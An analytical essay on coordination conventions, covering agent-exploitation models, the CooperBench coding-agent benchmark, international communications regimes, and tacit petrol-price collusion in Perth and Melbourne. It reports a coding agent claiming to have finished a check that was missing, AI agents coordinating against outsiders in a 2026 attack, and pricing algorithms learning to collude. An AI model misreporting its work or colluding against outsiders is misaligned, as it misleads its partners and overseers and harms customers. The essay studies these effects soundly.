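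The answer changes in a battle of the sexes. In a hypothetical town of Anns and Bens with the earlier payoffs of 3 and 2, every Ann meets only Bens, and everyone starts out going to Grand Central. Each person remembers their last three partners and chooses the place that does best against those three. Both Anns and Bens therefore switch to the post office once two of their last three partners were there. If slightly more than a fifth of the Bens always go to the post office, the whole town eventually moves there. Every Ann then gets 2 instead of 3 from each meeting, and every Ben gets 3 instead of 2.

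The Bens have exploited the Anns' readiness to adapt. Nobody lied, and no Ann made a mistake given what she had seen. Each committed Ben loses out at first, because he goes to the post office and finds nobody there. That may deter an individual, who would rather let other Bens take the loss. A company that runs a fifth of the Bens' agents could spread the losses over all of those agents and recover them later.

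The Anns would be safer if they had longer memories or could recognise that the same company controlled many of the agents they met. But either would also make them slower to adapt to a change that was good for everyone, such as leaving the station diner for a better restaurant. Designers therefore can't choose one fixed level of flexibility that is right in both cases.

### Coding agents that work worse in pairs

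*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination on work that companies already give to language models, rather than on artificial tasks such as naming games and disks on a board. The benchmark has 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

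This task is close to a common-interest game, since the pair succeeds only if both features work in the merged program, and a failed merge counts against both agents. Yet pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent adding both features. MiniMax-M2 showed a similar gap. Two smaller Qwen3 models lost less from working in pairs, but they also scored much lower alone.

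On a subset of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent brings an extra feature. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, all of them would succeed about 69% of the time with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual decline was steeper, so the agents were probably interfering with each other.

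The single agent sees both descriptions and one copy of the code, which gives it an advantage unrelated to skill. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, which they say usually gain from extra members, but they did not test people on these tasks. Two programmers who could only exchange short messages and never see each other's code might also do worse than one. Developers have since released newer models, so the 25% figure describes the agents tested and shouldn't be taken as a current limit.

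Agents that could send messages made significantly fewer conflicting edits in four of the five models, but they did not complete significantly more tasks. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, much as players at the Bargaining Table can agree on who takes which disk, but they often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their functions would use.

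Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a cause. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one did not answer a direct question.

Unreliable agents make dishonest ones harder to detect, because a broken promise from either looks the same to a partner deciding whom to trust. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agent gained nothing by this. In the Manchester stag hunt, by contrast, players who announced one choice and made another often did so for profit.

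Khatua and colleagues suspect that the agents fail to take account of each other's work partly because of how they were trained. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, because users may try to mislead them. But a coding agent working on a separate copy of the program has to accept its partner's word about changes it can't see. If this hypothesis is right, training agents to trust their partners would improve coordination on shared coding tasks but also make them easier to deceive when interests conflict.

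Their proposed remedies avoid some of that risk, because an agent can rely on a promise it can check without first deciding whether its partner is honest. Agents could paste the exact definition of a function they have written, agree on precise insertion points, and run a check on the combined code before either reports success. Some successful pairs did something similar without being instructed to. They divided the work explicitly and confirmed the division, or offered each other fully specified alternatives.

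## Observed conventions: technical standards, prices and effects on outsiders

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the payoffs and decided who counted as a player. Governments and firms settle coordination problems that nobody designed, and their choices affect people who have no part in making them.

### How states divided the gains from common rules

If two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency, listeners in both hear interference. A telephone call across a border needs compatible equipment at each end. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner compared four areas of international communications: broadcasting, radio spectrum allocation, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites). He asked when states had created a *regime* (shared principles, rules and decision-making procedures)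 and what had determined its content.

| Area | What states disagreed about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum before the 1970s, telecommunications before the 1980s | Little, since all wanted to avoid the same bad outcomes | Common rules with little conflict |
| Radio spectrum and telecommunications later | Which common rules to have | Common rules, after disputes that bargaining power mostly decided |
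| Radio broadcasting, remote sensing | Basic principles, with power very unequal | No common rules, and stronger states did as they pleased |

The top row describes something close to a pure coordination game, and the middle row describes a battle of the sexes. The same two areas moved from the top row to the middle row because new technologies changed what states wanted and how much power they had. States that had been content with the old rules began to press for different ones.

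Krasner thinks all parties would have been worse off without the regimes, but the states with more bargaining power gained most when the rules were in dispute. He criticises other scholars of international regimes for treating cooperation mainly as a problem of information and monitoring that clever institutions can solve. On his account, states had little trouble finding efficient arrangements but disagreed about which one to adopt, and their relative power decided the outcome.

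A small example shows how power can do this without any threat of force. Suppose Ann and Ben negotiate a satellite standard for their two countries. Ann's standard is worth 3 to her country and 2 to Ben's, while Ben's standard is worth 2 to her country and 3 to his. Without an agreement both countries get 0, so they could agree on either standard. Now suppose a new technology lets Ann's country earn 2.5 on its own. It will no longer accept Ben's standard, but Ben's country, which still gets 0 alone, will accept Ann's. If the technology instead earns Ann's country 3.5 alone, there will be no agreement. These three cases resemble Krasner's three rows, although in his last row the states also disagreed about principles.

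Ben's skill at coordination doesn't help him here. He can recognise at once that Ann's standard is the only one left, and his country still gets 2. The advantage comes from the fallback, as it did in the models of unequal conventions.

Four areas is a small sample, and it is hard to measure a state's power separately from its success in getting what it wants. A state with better satellites may also have had a better technical case for its preferred rules. Krasner's comparison is more convincing about timing, because conflict grew within the same two areas after technology changed what states stood to gain or lose.

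### Sweden changes sides

There was much less to divide when Sweden changed the side of the road it drove on. Swedes had driven on the left, although people in neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters rejected a change. Parliament approved one anyway, and the whole country moved to the right at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967.

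After that morning, hardly any driver had a reason to prefer a different side of the road from everyone else. People had disagreed about the switch because its costs were uneven. Bus operators, for instance, needed vehicles with doors on the other side. Those were one-time costs, but a country that accepts another's technical standard may be at a disadvantage for as long as the standard lasts.

Sweden also had a government that could set a date and enforce it, so drivers didn't have to guess what others would do. Krasner's states had no such authority above them, so the contrast between the two cases reflects this difference as well as the difference in payoffs.

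When Swedish drivers kept to the same side of the road, they also helped pedestrians, who need to know which way to look. But when sellers match their prices, they gain at their customers' expense.

### Why sellers need a focal point

Suppose that Ann and Ben own the only two petrol stations on a road, and earn these profits each day:

| Daily profit | Ben: high price | Ben: low price |
|---|---|---|
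| **Ann: high price** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Ann: low price** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

On any single day, each earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But they compete every day, so each can resolve to charge the low price from tomorrow onwards if the other undercuts today. Let δ be the weight that each puts on a day's profit compared with the profit of the day before. Neither will undercut if

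$$\frac{4}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 6+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. Owners who see each other's prices daily will usually care about tomorrow far more than that.

The threat can support many high prices, and Ann and Ben still have to settle on one. If Ann raises her price by 10 cents and Ben raises his by 5, she loses customers. Competition law generally forbids them to discuss prices, so they need a focal point. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. It requires both coordination skill and a credible threat, so cases of it are not evidence about coordination skill alone.

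Ann and Ben have nearly the same interests when they choose among the prices that their threats can support, since both would like a higher one. The proof that partners with identical payoffs can't exploit each other therefore nearly applies to them, but it doesn't rule out their exploiting drivers, because drivers aren't players in the game.

### Interest-rate ceilings and odd prices

A law can supply the focal point by accident. During the 1980s, many American states set a maximum interest rate for credit cards. Suppose that the ceiling is 18% and that competition would lead lenders to charge 15%. The ceiling then has no direct effect, but lenders may all settle on 18% because it is the one number they all have in mind. A customer who owes $1,000 then pays $30 a year more than under competition. If competition would have led to 20%, the same ceiling saves that customer $20 a year. Lenders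 charge 18% in both cases, so charging the ceiling rate does not prove collusion.

Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, built a statistical model to separate the two cases. In the working-paper version, they reported that most of the card issuers in their data faced a state ceiling and that well over half charged exactly that rate. They concluded that tacit collusion at non-binding ceilings was common in the early 1980s. This conclusion depends on how well the model works, because nobody can observe what a lender would have charged without a ceiling.

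By the end of the decade, collusion had grown harder to sustain as the card market became national. Two possible reasons are that lenders from different states had different ceilings in mind and that each lender had more rivals who might undercut it.

The custom of ending prices in certain digits may have a similar effect. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that American petrol stations charge more and change their prices less often in places where odd-numbered prices are common, particularly prices ending in 5 or 9. Stations that use only those two endings have two prices to choose from in each ten-cent range instead of ten, which makes it easier to match each other's prices. Lewis controlled for other characteristics of the local markets, but places where odd prices are common may still differ in unmeasured ways.

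### How petrol retailers in Perth learned to coordinate

These two studies show where prices were high, but give little idea of how sellers arrived at the focal point. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) followed that process almost day by day in Perth, a city of 1.7 million people in Western Australia.

The state government started a programme called Fuelwatch there in 2001 to help drivers compare prices. Every station must submit its next day's price by two in the afternoon and charge that price for 24 hours from six the next morning. The programme publishes the prices online, where rival retailers can see them as easily as drivers can. Byrne and de Roos collected about 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations, covering every station in the market from 2001 to the start of 2015.

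Perth's petrol prices moved in cycles. Most stations raised their prices by about 11 cents a litre, then cut them a little each day until the next increase. A station that raised its price before the others lost customers, so retailers had reason to raise prices together. Before 2009, increases could come on any day of the week, and cycles lasted 7 to 35 days on average.

1. In April 2009, after an oil-price shock had disrupted the cycle, BP began to raise its prices every Wednesday. BP was the largest retailer, with about 22% of stations. Its rivals followed each Thursday.
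2. In August, Caltex moved its increases to Friday, and the other retailers went with it. BP kept to Wednesday until the end of November, although its prices were 10–15% above its rivals' for two days of every week. A price war between BP and Caltex followed.
3. In March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on the Thursday. The next week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised theirs on Thursday. BP went back to Wednesday, but with only some of its stations.
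4. About ten weeks later, BP skipped Wednesday again. This time Coles and Woolworths did not raise any prices on the Thursday, so they evidently still needed BP to go first. When BP repeated the test in the following year or so, they raised their prices without its lead.
5. In August 2012, BP stopped going first altogether. The retailers went on raising prices together every Thursday, even though they had to choose their prices at the same time.

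The retailers adopted a second rule, to cut prices by exactly 2 cents on each of the other six days. If wholesale costs are steady and a station earns a margin of 17 cents a litre on Thursday, it earns 15 on Friday, 13 on Saturday and so on down to 5 on Wednesday, for an average of 11. An extra cent on Thursday adds a cent to the margin on every day of the week. Between March 2010 and July 2012, BP increased the margin on its Wednesday price rises from 14.2 to 17 cents, and its main rivals' typical Thursday price matched BP's exactly in 89% to 95% of weeks.

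After BP stopped signalling a price in advance, the retailers corrected their mistakes afterwards. A station priced 1 cent above the others on Thursday usually cut its price by 3 cents on Friday instead of 2. The other retailers could also raise their prices towards one that had set a higher price. Thursday margins kept rising, from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 in January 2015.

### What drivers paid

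The average margin in Perth was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. But petrol margins were rising across Australia at the time, so the new rules can't account for the whole difference. Byrne and de Roos therefore compared Perth with other Australian cities. Relative to those cities, Perth's margin rose by between 1.00 and 3.49 cents a litre, or 19% to 64%, depending on the years and weeks they included. A driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay between 50 cents and $1.75 more.

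The comparison accounts for national causes, but something else might have changed in Perth. Byrne and de Roos found no major change in the city's market structure, demand or policy between 2009 and 2015. They also found that neither wholesale costs nor the state of the economy predicted the weeks in which BP skipped its Wednesday increase.

Secret conversations are harder to rule out, and Byrne and de Roos acknowledge that they cannot exclude phone calls. In the University of Melbourne's *Study shows “tacit collusion” between retailers inflates the price of petrol*, Byrne said that they were not suggesting explicit collusion. The failed test in step 4 and the months BP spent charging more than its rivals look more like learning than like carrying out an agreed plan. This isn't conclusive, because coordination can be laborious even for retailers who do talk. Byrne has said that members of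 one Canadian petrol cartel made up to 65 calls in a day to arrange a single price increase.

Even if the retailers never spoke to each other, BP created a new focal point rather than finding an existing one. It signalled to rivals through its prices and lost sales by doing so. BP had to predict how rivals would interpret a price change and stick to its plan while they hesitated. Those abilities are close to understanding and commitment, which proponents of coordination skill consider more dangerous. Once the rule existed, following it took much less skill, since any retailer could raise prices on Thursday and then cut them by 2 cents a day.

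### Melbourne, where sellers argued over their shares

Petrol retailers in Melbourne took longer to reach an arrangement because they were also bargaining over how to divide the profits. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes this research, which Byrne presented at a workshop. The research covers six large retailers between 2007 and 2013. They subscribed to Informed Sources, a private service that showed them one another's prices at every station in near real time.

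BP and Coles usually raised their prices first. Woolworths followed some hours later and sold more petrol in the meantime. The delay was in effect a side payment that gave Woolworths a reason to accept the higher price. But Woolworths kept trying for a longer delay. When it waited too long, the leaders let prices collapse, once selling below wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne interprets these price wars as messages as well as punishments, since a leader could use one to reject an offer of "two extra hours". *Negotiating Coordination* likewise describes the wars as a source of information that helped the firms choose an equilibrium.

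For 18 months of the dispute, the day of the price increase drifted from Wednesday to Monday. Drivers did unusually well in that period because some stations were cheap while others were expensive. The retailers then changed the pricing structure so that a few stations would signal an increase and the rest would follow over several days, which left less to gain by holding out. The transition took about five years and raised margins by roughly 30%.

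Everyone lost in the laboratory versions of the battle of the sexes when players held out for their own favourite, but in Melbourne the retailers' customers gained from the same behaviour. If the retailers had been better at settling their differences, their customers would have started to pay higher prices sooner. Byrne suggests that this happened in Perth, where a government rule introduced to help drivers limited retailers to one price a day. Because they couldn't bargain over a few hours' delay, they had one less source of conflict and reached their new equilibrium more quickly and smoothly.

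The remedy in Melbourne had an unwelcome effect too. In 2014, Australia's competition regulator took Informed Sources to court. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to show how a platform can help firms signal through prices. Under the December 2015 settlement, Coles lost access to the service while its rivals kept theirs. Price competition then weakened, according to *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023).

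They attribute this to *strategic ignorance*. A retailer that can't see its rivals' price cuts can't respond to them quickly, so its own price becomes a commitment that the others can rely on. Schelling's parachutist gained in much the same way by breaking his radio, though he did so deliberately and left his partner worse off. Here the rivals also gained, as the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026) points out, and drivers paid more.

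### Pricing algorithms

Byrne told the workshop that revenue-management staff at the Melbourne retailers set the prices and often misread their rivals' intentions. Algorithms might make fewer such mistakes, but the evidence on how they behave comes from two quite different kinds of research.

Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law which argues that AI pricing could make collusion more likely even if firms don't communicate. This work includes simulations by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which simple learning programs set prices against each other many thousands of times. The programs came to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had told the programs to collude or given them a way to send messages. But they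 had a very long time to learn, in a market far more stable than a real one.

Market data measure what customers pay more directly, but it is harder to tell from them what the algorithm contributed. American landlords have used a platform called RealPage to share data on rents and vacancies, and a central algorithm recommends a rent to each of them, though the recommendations aren't binding. According to UNSW BusinessThink, Byrne said that research has linked the arrangement to rents higher than competition could explain. But this is weak evidence about coordination skill, because the algorithm is more like a consultant shared by competitors than like separate agents that find a focal point for themselves.

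The Melbourne results suggest that detailed, rapid data can be enough for retailers to coordinate prices without automated pricing. Byrne considers the 30% rise in margins comparable to documented cases of algorithm-assisted collusion in other countries. Better algorithms might shorten the time coordination takes. If programs let two retailers work out each other's intentions in a month instead of five years, drivers would lose the long period of disorder that kept some prices low. None of this research measures whether programs could speed up coordination that much.

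### Exclusion and collusion

Dafoe and colleagues anticipated harms of this kind in 2020. They write that cooperative competence should by definition improve the welfare of those who cooperate, but that it can harm people through exclusion or collusion. Exclusion occurs, for example, when reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trade with each other, or when greater unity within one country puts its rivals at risk. Collusion undermines competition that benefits society, as when students share exam answers or firms fix prices.

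In July 2026, AI agents coordinated against outsiders in a real attack. The evaluation organisation METR reported that August that the agents had exchanged messages, so this was not tacit coordination.

Regulators can search phone records or message logs for evidence of an agreement, but a convention may leave no such evidence. Perth's retailers left a public record of every price, yet it took researchers with 15 years of data to recognise the pattern. Byrne and de Roos note that competition law focuses on direct communication, mostly in words, and that high prices reached without it are generally legal. An agent that is good at coordinating could therefore harm customers without leaving the evidence these laws depend on.

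### Is broad cooperative competence beneficial?

Dafoe and colleagues reply with the hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to be good on balance. They offer two theoretical arguments and one historical argument, and present all three as plausible rather than proven.

One argument is that cooperation helps the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. If many people become better at cooperating, the direct benefits should often outweigh the secondary harms. Sweden's switch to driving on the right fits this argument well, because drivers avoided collisions and pedestrians and foreign visitors also benefited.

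Price coordination doesn't fit. Suppose that sellers raise their margin from m to m + Δ without any change in costs, and that sales fall from q₀ to q₁. Their profit changes by

$$(m+\Delta)q_1-mq_0=\Delta q_1-m(q_0-q_1)$$

If sellers raise their margin by Δ and then sell q₁ litres, customers pay Δq₁ more for those litres and also lose something by buying less. The sellers' gain therefore can't be larger than their customers' loss. For example, if the margin rises from 5 to 8.5 cents a litre and sales fall from 100 litres to 98, the sellers gain 333 cents and the customers pay 343 cents more for the 98 litres. These figures leave out effects on third parties, such as less pollution from petrol. When sellers coordinate like this, their benefit comes from the harm to outsiders.

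Equal skill at cooperating would not have made drivers and petrol retailers in Perth equal. This weakens a reply that Dafoe and colleagues could make, that their hypothesis requires competence to be widely shared and the drivers hadn't become better at cooperating. Four retailers operated about two-thirds of the stations, while hundreds of thousands of drivers each stood to save less than $2 a tank. Drivers would have to agree on something like a boycott, and each would be tempted to let others bear the inconvenience. They can save without coordinating by buying on Wednesday, when petrol is 12 cents a litre cheaper than on Thursday, but Byrne and de Roos estimate that only 10% to 15% of shoppers use the Fuelwatch website on a given day. Even on the cheapest day, margins were higher than before, because prices no longer fell close to cost.

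The second argument is that coercive gains cancel out while cooperative gains add up. Dafoe and colleagues say this often extends even to destructive abilities because of deterrence, and they give the restraint of nuclear-armed leaders as an example. Deterrence also works among petrol retailers, who each refrain from undercutting because the others could start a price war. But this restraint keeps prices high, so the abilities that cancel out between retailers don't cancel out for their customers. The retailers' gains in cooperative skill did add up, as the argument predicts, but at drivers' expense.

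The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells joined into organisms, and tribes gave way to cities and then states, so greater cooperative ability may favour groups that include more people. Krasner's regimes partly support this, since states that disagreed about the rules still preferred common rules to none. But a structure can outlast its rivals without being good for everyone in it, and the weaker states in Krasner's regimes had to live with rules that stronger states preferred.

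Tacit collusion among credit-card lenders weakened as the market became national. Cardholders benefited because lenders found it harder to coordinate, whereas in the other examples larger scale did good by creating a larger and more inclusive group.
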